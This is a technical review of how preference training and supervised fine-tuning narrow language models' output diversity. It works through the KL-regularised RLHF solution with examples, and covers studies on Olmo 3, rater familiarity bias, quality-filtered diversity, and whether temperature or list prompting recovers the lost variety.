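Researchers would collect the same number of words from each checkpoint, verify the claims, merge duplicates, and compare the number of true claims at equal coverage. They would record refusals separately and report results with and without them. They would then ask every checkpoint about each true claim that any checkpoint had made, first as an open question and then as multiple choice. If the chat model mentioned a flood less often than its base model but could still give the date in answer to the open question, chat tuning would have changed only which facts the model states unprompted. If it could only pick the date from a list, chat tuning would have weakened its recall.

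## Why would preference training narrow the output?

RLHF trains a model to get a high reward without moving too far from the original model. A single formula combines both aims and has an exact solution, so researchers can calculate how varied a perfectly trained model's answers would be. This solution explains some of the narrowing. Raters' tastes and supervised fine-tuning (SFT) may add to it, and real training often ends far from the exact solution.

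### The objective and its solution

For a single prompt, let P₀(y) be the probability that the starting model gives to answer y, P(y) the probability after training, and r(y) the reward. RLHF looks for the P that maximises

J = Σ P(y) × r(y) − β × KL(P, P₀)

KL(P, P₀) = Σ P(y) × log [P(y) / P₀(y)]

The sums run over all possible answers, and the logarithms are natural. The first part of J is the average reward. The KL divergence is zero when P equals P₀ and grows as they move apart. Some papers, including the one by Dierking and colleagues, use β for the inverse of the penalty's weight, so a large β there means a weak penalty.

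The solution is

P\*(y) = P₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities sum to 1. To check this, rearrange the solution to get r(y) = β log [P\*(y) / P₀(y)] + β log Z, and put that into J. The P₀ terms cancel, which leaves

J = β log Z − β × KL(P, P\*)

Z doesn't depend on P, and a KL divergence is never negative, so J is largest when P equals P\*. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) uses this identity to show that RLHF amounts to pulling a model towards a fixed target. DPO has the same target.

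The reward and β appear in the solution only as the ratio r/β. Doubling every reward therefore has the same effect as halving β, and the same β can mean a strong penalty in one study and a weak one in another.

### From a small majority to near-unanimity

Suppose a prompt has two possible answers, A and B, and 60% of people prefer A. Under the usual model of preferences, the two rewards differ by the logarithm of the odds, log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. If the starting model gives A and B equal probability, the odds of A in the solution are 1.5 raised to the power 1/β. At β = 1, the odds are 1.5, and the model produces A 60% of the time. At β = 0.1, they are 1.5¹⁰, or about 58, and it produces A about 98% of the time.

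| People who prefer A | A chosen, β = 1 | A chosen, β = 0.1 | A chosen, β = 0.05 | A chosen, β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 59.9% | 69.0% | 98.2% |
| 60% | 60% | 98.3% | 99.97% | over 99.9999% |
| 80% | 80% | 99.9999% | over 99.9999% | over 99.9999% |

*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) uses social choice theory, which studies how to combine many people's preferences into one decision. It shows that an answer's final probability is proportional to its starting probability times s^(1/β), where s is the share of people who prefer that answer. Developers typically set β between 0.01 and 0.1, so training raises the share to a power between 10 and 100. This can give the more popular answer almost all of the probability, even when its majority is small.

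*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) uses the same solution to argue that a KL penalty prevents mode collapse, because every answer the starting model could give keeps a probability above zero. The probabilities do stay above zero, but in the table's 80% row at β = 0.1, the minority's answer comes up about once in a million attempts, which is too rare for anyone using the model to notice.

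The same amplification could reduce the variety of methods a model uses. Slocum and colleagues imagine a hard geometry problem where 60% of the preferred solutions use classical constructions and 40% use coordinates, but only coordinates lead to the answer. At β = 0.1, a model that initially used both methods equally often would end up using coordinates in fewer than 2% of its attempts. Ten attempts would include at least one with coordinates about 16% of the time, compared with more than 99% if the model had kept the 60/40 split.

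Slocum and colleagues also apply the argument to synonyms, saying that a perfectly trained model would use one of two words nearly all the time even if people had no strong preference between them. But this depends on β. With a 51% preference, the model would use the favoured word 98% of the time at β = 0.01, but only 60% at β = 0.1. If people were exactly indifferent, training would not change the balance between the words.

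Amplifying a majority can be useful when raters disagree only because of random error. Slocum and colleagues used a dataset in which raters disagreed 37% of the time, and they cite evidence that much of this disagreement was random error. If 60% of raters identify the more accurate of two answers and 40% misread the question, always choosing the majority's answer is better than matching the 60/40 split. The reward model can't separate such errors from real differences in taste, because it receives the same comparisons in both cases.

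### What if the starting model already has a favourite?

A β of 1 reproduces people's preferences only if the starting model gives both answers equal probability, which it rarely does. Suppose it gives B a probability of 99%, while 60% of people prefer A. At β = 1, the penalty keeps the trained model close to the starting model, and it chooses A only 1.5% of the time. Weakening the penalty by lowering β to 0.1 raises that to 37%, and lowering β to 0.05 raises it to 97%, which exaggerates the raters' preference.

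In *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) use the term preference collapse for the extreme case, in which the trained model virtually ignores a minority preference. They trace it to a lopsided starting model and show that it can happen at β = 1, even with a reward model that represents people's preferences perfectly. Replacing the KL divergence with other standard measures of distance doesn't remove the bias.

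Xiao and colleagues measured how lopsided real models are by drawing two answers to each prompt from Llama 2 7B and from OPT 1.3B and comparing the answers' probabilities. Very often, one answer was vastly more probable than the other, while the reward model's preferences were much more balanced. They suspect that length is partly responsible. An answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so ten extra tokens with a probability of 0.5 each make it about a thousand times less probable.

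This is weak evidence that minority views disappear. A view's share of a model's output is the combined probability of all the texts that express it, and there may be millions of them. One long essay in favour of a tax can be far less probable than one short essay against it, even if half of the model's essays favour the tax.

Researchers also disagree about the cause. Slocum and colleagues attribute the loss of variety to the KL penalty, whereas *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes it to the goal of maximising average reward, which the penalty counteracts. The second explanation fits the formula better. Without the penalty, the solution would put all its probability on the highest-scoring answer, even if only 51% of people preferred it.

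Slocum and colleagues are right, however, that the penalty does two jobs at once. It can be split into two parts:

−β × KL(P, P₀) = β × (entropy of P) + β × Σ P(y) × log P₀(y)

The KL penalty, whose weight is β, has one part that rewards variety and another that rewards answers to which the starting model assigned high probability. Developers who raise β to preserve variety therefore also push the model more strongly towards those answers.

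### Why rare good answers stay rare

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, compare the probabilities of any two answers, a and b, in the solution. Z cancels, so

log [P\*(a) / P\*(b)] = log [P₀(a) / P₀(b)] + [r(a) − r(b)] / β

If the two rewards are equal, the last term is zero, and the answers keep their starting ratio whatever the value of β. Suppose a model solves a maths problem with algebra in 20% of its attempts and with a diagram in 1%, and gets it wrong in the other 79%. A program gives every correct solution a reward of 1 and every wrong one 0. With a very small β, perfect training would remove nearly all the errors and produce algebra about 95% of the time and diagrams about 5%. Diagrams would become more common, but algebra would still be 20 times as common as diagrams.

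A rare answer can overtake a common one if its reward is higher by more than β times the logarithm of the ratio of their starting probabilities. If the common answer starts out 20 times as likely, about 57% of raters must prefer the rare one at β = 0.1, and more than 95% at β = 1. Preference training with a weak penalty (small β) can therefore promote an unusual answer that raters like slightly better, but it then suppresses the usual one.

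GX-Chen and colleagues argue that, under common settings, the solution has a single peak, so it doesn't give high probability to all the good answers. More computing power or better training would not help, because even a perfectly trained model would match the same narrow target. One cause they identify is a small β combined with unequal rewards. At β = 0.001, a difference of 0.1 in reward makes the better of two equally likely answers more than 10⁴³ times as probable as the other. The other cause is equal rewards combined with very unequal starting probabilities, as in the algebra example.

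The second cause explains why reinforcement learning doesn't add variety, but not why it would reduce it. If correct answers stay in the same proportions to one another, they are as varied as they were before training, and only the variety of wrong answers is lost.

GX-Chen and colleagues also conclude that β, the rewards and the starting probabilities affect narrowing more than the direction of the KL divergence, which is a common explanation for it. KL divergence isn't symmetric, and RLHF normally uses the version written above, called reverse KL. Forward KL swaps the two models. Many researchers associate reverse KL with settling on one peak of a target and forward KL with covering every peak. GX-Chen and colleagues show that this holds for models too simple to match the target. A flexible model can match a target with several peaks using either version, and the penalty can also produce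 a single-peaked target with either version.

### Do raters prefer familiar text?

Equally good answers keep their starting ratio only if raters score them equally. Jiayi Zhang, Simon Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, propose that they don't. Psychologists have found that people tend to like what is familiar and easy to process, so raters may favour the more typical of two equally good answers. Zhang, Yu and colleagues model this as

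r(y) = true quality + α × log P₀(y)

where α is the strength of the bias, and the starting model's probability stands in for how typical the text is. With this reward, the solution becomes

P\*(y) ∝ P₀(y)^(1 + α/β) × exp(true quality / β)

Training raises the probability ratio between two equally good answers to the power 1 + α/β. If α equals β, a metaphor that was four times as likely as an equally good alternative becomes 16 times as likely. For equally good answers, this is like lowering the temperature, except that it applies to whole answers instead of single tokens. A small bias has more effect when β is small, because the exponent depends on α/β.

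The researchers tested for the bias using HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They took nearly 7,000 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, and checked whether raters found the more probable answer more helpful. They did, and the estimated α was about 0.6 with probabilities from either of two base models, Llama 3.1 405B and GLM-4.5. With that α and a β of 0.1, the exponent would be 7, which would turn a starting ratio of 2 into 128. This is only an illustration, because α depends on the scale of the reward.

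However, equally correct answers can differ in quality. One may be clumsy or rambling, and a base model would probably assign it a lower probability too. Raters who marked it down for being hard to read would produce a positive α even if they had no preference for familiar text. The result shows that raters score probable text higher, but it doesn't show that familiarity is the reason, or how much familiarity contributes to a trained model's narrowness.

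Juzek and Ward measured a 52.4% preference for words typical of AI writing. If that preference is real, a model that starts out equally likely to choose these words or their alternatives would, after perfect training, choose them 72% of the time at β = 0.1 and 87% of the time at β = 0.05, where β is the weight of the penalty for departing from the original model.

Human familiarity bias can't directly explain Olmo 3's loss of variety under DPO, because the model's preference data came from language models. Training with DPO on pairs that favour a large model's answer over a small model's can teach a model to write like the larger one, whether or not anybody prefers familiar text.

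### How supervised fine-tuning narrows output without a reward

SFT makes the example answers as probable as possible, without using a reward. As Dierking and colleagues note, if each prompt has one example answer, the model scores best by giving that answer a probability of 1. If a prompt appears many times with different answers, the model scores best by matching their frequencies. SFT would therefore keep a 60/40 split in the examples at 60/40, whereas RLHF at β = 0.1 would turn a 60/40 preference into 98/2.

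Most prompts in an SFT dataset have only one answer, and users ask questions that aren't in the dataset, so the model being trained has to generalise from answers to other prompts. If one chat model wrote all those answers, the new model learns the metaphors that chat model uses most and its tendency to repeat them.

Rare answers can also drop out by chance. Suppose a teacher model compares time to a worm once in a thousand metaphors. A dataset of 500 of its metaphors has about a 61% chance of missing the comparison entirely. Training on such a dataset does nothing to preserve the comparison in the new model, and if that model later writes examples for another, the next dataset may lose more of the rare answers. Shumailov and colleagues (2024), cited by Karouzos and colleagues, found that models progressively lose rare material when they are trained repeatedly on other models' output.

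In Olmo 3, the narrowing is clearest on questions with many legitimate answers. The Think line, whose SFT examples came from two teachers, lost 78% of its base model's embedding diversity on contested topics, compared with an average of 62% after SFT. Karouzos and colleagues argue that two teachers can't represent the range of perspectives such questions need. They also found that diversity fell further on easier maths problems. After SFT, the Think model lost 64% of the base model's diversity on school maths problems, where it was right 92% of the time, and 46% on geometry problems, where it was right 50% of the time. An easy problem often has one dominant solution, which both teachers would probably use.

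The direction of the KL divergence helps explain why SFT can remove more from a model's output than reinforcement learning does. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book-length guide, describes SFT as minimising forward KL and reinforcement learning as minimising reverse KL. Under forward KL, a model scores badly if it gives low probability to any of the training examples, so it has to shift probability to them from other outputs. Under reverse KL, only the answers the model produces count, so it can improve one kind of answer and leave the others unchanged.

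The guide uses this argument to explain why models forget old skills, which is a different problem from giving less varied answers to one request. But the argument is consistent with the small loss in Olmo 3's RL-Zero models, which had no SFT.

### Does real training follow the theory?

The theory most directly predicts that a larger β preserves more of the starting model's variety, at least when the starting model is more varied than the raters' favourites. The experiments by Dierking and colleagues are broadly consistent with this. With both RLHF and DPO, a weaker penalty made models harder to steer towards the view they hadn't been trained on. The theory also explains why their RLHF models collapsed onto one view just as far with 75% agreement in the preference data as with 100%, since both levels of agreement produce a nearly unanimous solution when the penalty is very weak.

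Xiao and colleagues' results are less clear. As they raised β from 0.1 to 0.5 to 1, the entropy of Llama 2 7B's output rose from 0.92 to 1.01 to 1.05, as predicted, but the change was small. OPT 1.3B showed no consistent trend, with entropies of 1.85, 1.79 and 1.84.

Kirk and colleagues found that variety fell when they raised β, but did not identify the cause. The prediction was that variety would rise, because the solution approaches the more varied SFT model as β grows.

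The models may have been far from the exact solution because they were trained for a fixed 750 steps with 80% of their layers frozen. Another possibility is that training responded more strongly to the part of the penalty that favours the starting model's likely answers than to the part that rewards variety. A larger β would then push the model towards a few likely summaries. Neither explanation has direct evidence, and the result remains a problem for anyone who treats β as a simple control for diversity.

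In other experiments, variety fell much less than the solution would suggest. GX-Chen and colleagues used a reward model and two common reinforcement-learning algorithms to train Qwen3 1.7B on real users' requests, then tested it on creative questions.

| Model | Training reward | Embedding diversity | Distinct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10.94 | 0.220 | 4.01 |
| After GRPO | 14.80 | 0.193 | 3.96 |
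| After RLOO | 15.56 | 0.192 | 3.88 |

The reward rose considerably, but embedding diversity fell by only about 12%, and changes in the number of distinct answers were within the margin of error. A model that had reached a single-peaked solution would have given nearly the same answer every time. Developers usually stop training long before that point, because reward models become unreliable when optimised too hard. The length of training can therefore matter as much as β.

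Olmo 3's reinforcement learning had no KL penalty (β = 0). If the answers had unequal rewards, the solution would be to always give the highest-scoring one. But if a program gives every correct answer the same reward, any mixture of correct answers is equally good, and the formula doesn't determine how varied the model's output will be. That depends on the path of training, so the theory is consistent with both the slight gain in variety in the Think line and the slight loss in Instruct.

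Training can also narrow a model's output more than the optimal solution to the training objective would. GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 3B to produce a random whole number that was either 1 or 2, and rewarded both equally. By their formula, the two numbers should have kept their starting ratio. Instead, in all but one of the ordinary training runs, at several values of β, the model ended up producing only one of them, usually 1, which had been more likely at the start.

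Part of the reason may be that the model trains on its own answers, so training reinforces a common answer more often than a rare one. In the simplest case, where the model has one adjustable score per answer and no KL penalty, two correct answers with the same reward r change as follows:

growth rate of log [P(a) / P(b)] = [P(a) − P(b)] × (r − average reward)

As long as the model still makes some mistakes, r is above the average, and the more common answer increases its lead. For example, if the model says 1 half the time, 2 a fifth of the time and something invalid otherwise, the gap between 1 and 2 grows. It stops growing once every answer is valid, so this effect alone wouldn't eliminate 2. But each training step uses only a limited sample of answers, and an answer that has become rare may not appear in it. A KL penalty should pull the ratio of 1s to 2s back towards its starting value,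 but at β = 0.001 the pull is very weak.

DPO can miss the solution for a different reason: it usually trains on a fixed set of answer pairs without sampling new answers from the model, so it gets no direct information about answers outside those pairs. Karouzos and colleagues cite findings by Razin and colleagues (2025) that DPO can shift probability to answers nobody intended to favour, and by Ma and colleagues (2025) that it tends to lower the rejected answer's probability more than it raises the preferred one's. If the rejected answer was merely the less popular of two good ones, DPO makes a good answer less likely, and the freed probability may go to an answer that no rater compared.

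## Is the lost variety only the loss of bad answers?

A narrower range of answers is a loss only if some of the missing answers were worth having, and much of what a base model writes isn't. It gets facts wrong, drifts off the question and sometimes replies to an ordinary request with a block of raw data. Diversity scores count all of this as variety. The base version of Olmo 3 7B got about half of its attempts at school maths problems right, and the finished Think model got 93% right. Removing the base model's errors would lower its diversity score even if it kept every correct method. On this view, variety falls mostly because the answers improve, and a raw diversity score counts that improvement as a loss.

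Researchers can test the objection by measuring quality-filtered diversity, the variety among answers that pass a quality check, though the result depends on which check they use.

### One long answer in place of several short ones

In *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024) argue that chat tuning mostly removes unhelpful content and gathers the useful content into one longer answer. They compared the base and chat versions of Llama 2 7B on 434 short questions about controversial topics and 50 open-ended requests for information or advice. They also tested the base model with a prompt containing instructions and three example answers. The temperature was 0.5, and GPT-4 rated the answers' helpfulness from 1 to 5. Word overlap is the share of word stems that two answers to the same question have in common.

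| | Base | Base with examples | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controversial questions: words per answer | 37 | 203 | 412 |
| Controversial questions: word overlap | 0.17 | 0.23 | 0.36 |
| Controversial questions: helpfulness | 2.21 | 4.00 | 4.78 |
| Open-ended requests: words per answer | 149 | 261 | 552 |
| Open-ended requests: word overlap | 0.11 | 0.24 | 0.34 |
| Open-ended requests: helpfulness | 3.08 | 4.34 | 4.94 |

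The chat model's answers were more alike, but they were also longer and more helpful. To check whether anything useful was lost, Lake and colleagues drew five base answers to each open-ended request and had GPT-4 rate how fully a chat answer covered the information in each one. Where the chat answer left a lot out, the base answer was usually unhelpful. Helpful base answers mostly made points that the chat answer also made.

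On the controversial questions, most of the base model's answers said either yes or no, while most of the chat model's presented both sides. Lake and colleagues describe this as a shift from distributional pluralism, where different answers express different views, to Overton pluralism, where a single answer covers the range of reasonable views. Per-input diversity scores measure only the loss of variety across answers. Someone who asks a question once may well see more viewpoints from the chat model.

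The test has limits. For open-ended requests, the chat answer was about four times as long as each base answer it had to cover, which made coverage easier. Five samples at a low temperature would also rarely include an idea that the base model offers once in a hundred answers. The test therefore suggests that common, useful points survive chat tuning, but it provides little evidence about rare ones. GPT-4 also judged both coverage and helpfulness. If it undervalued answers that an assistant wouldn't normally give, that would explain some of the link between the two.

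Lake and colleagues also studied only question answering and excluded most writing tasks. A model can merge five short lists of advice into one long list, but it can't do the same with five stories.

### Variety among programs that run

Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, built the quality check into the score:

effective semantic diversity = number of different valid answers / number of answers

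The researchers took 108 programming competition problems and removed the goal, leaving only a description of the input. For example, a model might be told that it will receive sets of four numbers and must write any function that processes them. The model wrote 32 programs for each task. A program was valid if it ran without an error and returned a value on every test input. Two programs counted as the same if they returned the same outputs on all the inputs, however differently they were written. This check needs no human or model judge, and renaming variables can't raise the diversity score.

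Shypula and colleagues tested base, SFT and preference-tuned versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3.1. All the chat-tuned groups scored higher than the base models on effective semantic diversity. The table compares preference-tuned models with SFT models. Each effect size is the difference in averages divided by the standard deviation, and by convention an effect above 0.8 or below -0.8 is large.

| Measure | Effect of preference training |
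|---|---|
| Share of programs that are valid | +0.97 |
| Effective semantic diversity | +0.77 |
| Variety of word sequences | −0.83 |
| Variety of program structure | −1.30 |
| Embedding distance | −1.86 |
| Variety of behaviour among valid programs only | −1.31 |

The preference-tuned models scored higher because more of their programs ran. For example, if an SFT model writes 32 programs, of which 12 are valid and 11 behave differently from one another, it scores 11/32, or 0.34. A preference-tuned model with 24 valid programs and 15 distinct behaviors scores 15/32, or 0.47, even though over a third of its valid programs are duplicates.

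The last row of the table counts against the objection, since variety also fell among the programs that passed. This matters more as the number of attempts grows. Someone who can test programs automatically can discard the failures and keep sampling, but a model that repeats itself may run out of new programs sooner. The validity check was also lenient. A function that sums its inputs and one that sums them and then adds one would count as two different valid programs.

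For stories, Shypula and colleagues had GPT-4.1 mini rate the quality of each story and the similarity of pairs, all on a scale from 0 to 1. A pair's score was

quality of story 1 × quality of story 2 × (1 − similarity)

This formula builds in a particular trade-off between quality and variety, so a more repetitive pair of stories can score higher if its quality is high enough. Two stories of quality 0.9 with a similarity of 0.8 score 0.162, while two stories of quality 0.5 with a similarity of 0.4 score 0.150.

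In the paper's statistical tests, preference-tuned models scored well above SFT and base models on this measure and used more varied wording. But the raw scores in its appendix don't fit those results. The preference-tuned Tulu models, which the Allen Institute built on Llama, beat the matching SFT model in only 10 of 21 comparisons. Meta's own chat models scored below their base models in 10 of 12. The result for programs is much better supported than the result for stories.

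### Correct answers in Olmo 3

Karouzos and colleagues divided Olmo 3's loss of variety into two parts: the removal of wrong answers, and narrowing among the right ones. They measured the mean embedding distance among all 16 answers to a prompt, then among only the correct ones. If A is the distance among all answers and C is the distance among correct answers, the share of the drop that remains after filtering is

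(C of base − C of chat) / (A of base − A of chat)

They put this share at 83% on IFEval (a test of checkable instructions), 57–64% on three sets of maths problems, 38% on MBPP (short programming tasks) and under 10% on HumanEval (another programming test). The table gives their distances for the base and finished Instruct models, and the resulting shares.

| Task | All answers, base | All answers, Instruct | Correct answers, base | Correct answers, Instruct | Share remaining |
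|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 0.349 | 0.154 | 0.333 | 0.155 | 91% |
| School maths (GSM8K) | 0.172 | 0.078 | 0.135 | 0.074 | 65% |
| Algebra | 0.146 | 0.057 | 0.119 | 0.057 | 70% |
| Geometry | 0.198 | 0.101 | 0.145 | 0.087 | 60% |
| MBPP | 0.291 | 0.069 | 0.196 | 0.058 | 62% |
| HumanEval | 0.411 | 0.093 | 0.123 | 0.091 | 10% |

Most of the calculated shares are somewhat higher than the published ones, but the MBPP share is much higher, at 62% instead of 38%. The Think model's share on MBPP is similar, at 65%. Since 62% and 38% add up to 100%, the paper may have mistakenly reported the share due to removing errors. A comparison of program structure also points to real narrowing on MBPP. Among correct programs, the average structural difference fell from 0.93 in the base model to 0.59 in Think, on a scale from 0 to 1.

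The share is high on IFEval partly because an answer counts as correct if it follows an instruction such as a word limit, whatever else it contains. Filtering removes more than half of the base model's answers, but those that remain are almost as varied as the full set. On HumanEval, the base model rarely succeeded, though the paper gives its accuracy as 1.6% in one place and 18% in another. Measuring variety among correct answers requires at least two of them, so the base model's variety score probably comes from the easiest problems, where one solution is obvious. Its correct answers would then look less varied than they might be on a typical problem, which would understate the narrowing.

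Removing errors therefore explains part of the loss on every task, and perhaps nearly all of it on HumanEval, but it leaves more than half of the loss on maths problems unexplained. Correct answers to a maths problem share the same result, so they differ only in their working or wording, and embedding distance can't separate the two.

### What repeated attempts gain

Variety has a practical use even when a question has one right answer. In majority voting, a model attempts a problem several times and a program picks the most frequent answer. Suppose a model gets a problem right 40% of the time. The right answer will usually win the vote if the wrong attempts give many different answers, but it will usually lose if they all give the same one.

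On the school maths problems, voting over 16 attempts raised the Olmo 3 base model's accuracy from 56% to 80%. Think gained only 0.4 percentage points, but it was already right 93% of the time, so voting had little left to correct. A single attempt by Think was more accurate than voting over 16 attempts by the base model.

Comparing models at equal accuracy is more informative. On algebra problems, the RL-Zero model trained on maths and the Think model with its reasoning switched off both scored about 49%. Voting added 15 points for RL-Zero and 7 for Think, and RL-Zero's correct solutions were twice as varied. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the larger gain to this variety. But correct solutions count as the same vote whatever method they use, so the more direct cause is probably that RL-Zero's errors were more scattered. Trying more methods may also lead to more varied errors.

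On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, voting lowered the accuracy of every model, including the base model, because the most frequent answer was often a misconception.

When a program can check each attempt, one success is enough, without voting. On MBPP, the base model solved 24% of the tasks in a single attempt and Instruct solved 38%. With 16 attempts, the base model solved 54% and Instruct 53%. Instruct lost its lead because its extra attempts solved fewer new tasks. Think kept a small lead, at 58%.

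### Better stories, fewer kinds of story

Stories are harder to assess because they have no correct answer to check against. The Vendi score fell from 6.9 out of a possible 16 for the Olmo 3 base model to about 2.6 for both Think and Instruct. The judge, GPT-4.1 mini, preferred the stories from Think and Instruct to the base model's more than 97% of the time. The RL-Zero models kept the variety but didn't improve the stories, so no model in this family both kept the base model's variety and wrote clearly better stories.

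These win rates show that the judge found the typical chat story better, but not that only bad stories disappeared. The judge compared stories in pairs, so a model that wrote the same excellent story every time could win just as often. The base model was also a weak comparison, because at a temperature of 0.6 many of its stories probably repeated their own phrases.

A better test would keep only the base model's good stories and measure how varied they are. It would need a large sample, since the base model won fewer than 3% of its comparisons with the chat models. It would also need human judges, because a chat model may rate stories like its own more highly.

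Evidence from people writing with a model's help partly avoids this problem. According to Shypula and colleagues, Padmakumar and He (2023) found that essays written with an RLHF-tuned model were more alike than those written with a base model. The writers could reject nonsensical suggestions, so nonsense is unlikely to explain the whole difference. The loss is also avoidable, since Springer and colleagues' labels preserved most of a model's range of subjects.

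The loss of variety matters more when someone reads many stories. A parent who wants one bedtime story is better off with the chat model, but a teacher whose thirty pupils all asked it for a story may receive only three different plots.

### Where should answers agree?

Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues (2025), in *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization*, argue that a single diversity score can't show whether a difference between answers is useful or harmful, because that depends on the request. They divide requests into eight types.

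| Type of request | Example | What should vary |
|---|---|---|
| One correct answer | The largest Spanish-speaking country | Nothing |
| Many correct answers | Name one Spanish-speaking country | The answer |
| Random choice | Roll an imaginary die | The outcome |
| Problem with one solution | How many divisors does 196 have? | The method |
| Open-ended problem or design | Design a comfortable, low-energy room | The approach |
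| Encyclopedia question | Why is Isaac Newton famous? | The factual perspective |
| Creative writing | Tell me a riddle | Plot, tone, genre and similar elements |
| Advice or opinion | A good Mother's Day gift | The view or suggestion |

By this scheme, convergence is an improvement when a model is asked to name the largest Spanish-speaking country and a defect when it is asked to roll an imaginary die. Many requests call for both agreement and variety. Every answer to how many divisors 196 has should be nine, but a student who didn't follow one explanation could use a different one.

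To check the scheme, Jain and colleagues asked 22 people whether the answers in 105 pairs differed meaningfully. Half saw the relevant definition from the scheme and half saw only a general one, and the two groups' majority judgements correlated at 0.90. When chat models judged the pairs using the scheme, their judgements correlated at 0.90 to 0.94 with those of the people given the general definition, compared with 0.78 for embedding distance and 0.63 for differences in vocabulary. The study was small and left out maths problems. Some of the pairs came from prompts that asked for exactly the differences the scheme describes, which probably made the judges' task easier.

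Jain and colleagues then tried to increase the variety of five chat models' answers by telling the models which kind of difference each request called for. On questions with one correct answer, higher temperatures and general requests for a different answer produced about two different answers in five attempts, so at least one was wrong. With the task-specific instructions, the three commercial models kept giving a single answer.

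On the other types of request, GPT-4o's answers became more varied with little loss of quality when three models graded them against a checklist written for each request. GPT-4o was one of the three graders, so it graded some of its own answers. Scores from a general reward model dropped a lot as vocabulary became more varied. The smaller open models lost more quality than the commercial ones, partly because they often misjudged the type of request. If the checklist scores are right, some of the answers missing from a chat model's usual output are good.

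## Is the lost range erased or only hard to reach?

Strictly speaking, chat tuning erases nothing, because a chat model gives every possible text a probability above zero. In practice, an answer that would come up once in a billion attempts is effectively lost unless something makes it more likely. Researchers have tried to recover such answers by changing how they sample from the finished chat model, how they prompt it, or how they train it.

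Changing the prompt and changing the training method test different things. If a chat model gives a missing answer after a change of prompt, and the prompt didn't supply that answer, the model's weights must still have held it. A new training method that avoids the loss shows that the loss wasn't inevitable, but it doesn't show what remains in models tuned in the usual way.

### Raising the temperature

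Suppose at one point in a story a chat model gives the expected word a probability of 98% and a good but unusual word 1%. It spreads the last 1% evenly over 10,000 words that don't fit. The table shows how these probabilities change as the temperature rises.

| Temperature | Expected word | Unusual word | All unsuitable words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 98.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 1.2 | 89.0% | 1.9% | 9.1% |
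| 1.4 | 64.0% | 2.4% | 33.6% |
| 2.0 | 8.9% | 0.9% | 90.2% |

The unusual word's probability never rises much above 2.4%, because a higher temperature raises the probability of the 10,000 unsuitable words far more. At temperature 1.2, more than 99% of texts with 50 such word choices would contain at least one unsuitable word. Applying top-p at 0.9 to the original probabilities would remove both the unsuitable words and the unusual one.

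Verine, Le Bronnec and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Diversity in Language Models*, found a similar pattern in real models. They distinguish precision, the share of a model's texts that are plausible, from recall, the share of plausible texts that the model covers. Random nonsense raises most diversity scores but not recall. In theory, raising the temperature can increase recall at first, but eventually lowers it if only a small part of the vocabulary fits at each point. To estimate the size of that part, they counted the most likely tokens that made up 90% of a strong model's probability. These were less than 0.1% of the vocabulary in programming problems and about 4% in stories.

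Verine and colleagues tested how recall changes as temperature rises. In a toy multiplication task, recall rose and then dropped to zero. In story writing and programming contests, it rose little or not at all before it fell. For the contests, they used tuned versions of Llama 3.1 and measured recall as the number of extra problems a model solved when it had 100 attempts instead of one. Their results show that raising the temperature is a poor way to widen a model's range. They didn't compare chat models with base models, so the results don't show what share of the range lost in chat tuning a higher temperature recovers.

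Slocum and colleagues found that raising the temperature made a DPO-trained model's answers differ more from one another, but their quality dropped quickly above temperature 1. At 1.4, one of the model's two-sentence stories about a doctor broke down into fragments of what looks like program code.

### Asking for several answers at once

Zhang, Yu and colleagues, who proposed that raters prefer familiar text, also developed a remedy called Verbalized Sampling. In this method, the user asks the model for several answers in one reply, such as five jokes about coffee, with a probability for each. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes an optional last step in which a program picks one of the jokes at random according to the stated probabilities.

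Asking for a list can bring out answers that separate requests almost never produce. Suppose a chat model has only five metaphors for time, with probabilities of 0.9, 0.06, 0.03, 0.009 and 0.001. Five separate requests would give about 1.5 different metaphors on average. If it instead writes one list of five without repeats, it has to use all of them, including the one it would otherwise give once in a thousand attempts. The prompt doesn't mention that metaphor, so it must come from the model's weights.

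In creative writing, Zhang, Yu and colleagues report that their prompting method produces 1.6 to 2.1 times the diversity of an ordinary prompt, with no loss of factual accuracy or safety. That ratio compares two ways of prompting the same chat model, so it doesn't measure how much of the base model's diversity the method recovers. Doubling the diversity of a chat model that had kept 34% of its base model's diversity, as Olmo 3 Instruct did, would bring it to 68%, while doubling from 60% would bring it to 120%, more than the base model had.

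Springer and colleagues did compare chat models with base models, using a similar prompt without probabilities. The prompt helped, but the chat models still fell well short of their base versions.

The stated probabilities in Verbalized Sampling may add little. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared the method with a plain request for all the answers to simple questions. With up to 100 answers, the plain request covered 92% of the possible answers for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and 93% for GPT-4o, while the original Verbalized Sampling prompt covered 89% and 78%. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from generating each answer with the earlier ones in context.

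*Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) lists another prompting method alongside Verbalized Sampling, called String Seed of Thought. The model first writes a random string, then derives its answer from that string. This suits tasks such as rolling an imaginary die, where a chat model can name all the outcomes but keeps choosing the same one.

### Can changes at inference undo the loss?

Karouzos and colleagues conclude from the Olmo 3 checkpoints that the loss of diversity "cannot be addressed at inference time alone". Their experiment does not contradict the gains from prompting, because it did not include any prompt that asked for several answers. They instead stopped the Think models from reasoning before they answered. Each of the 16 answers still came from a separate run of the same request, so, unlike when it writes a list, the model had no access to its earlier answers.

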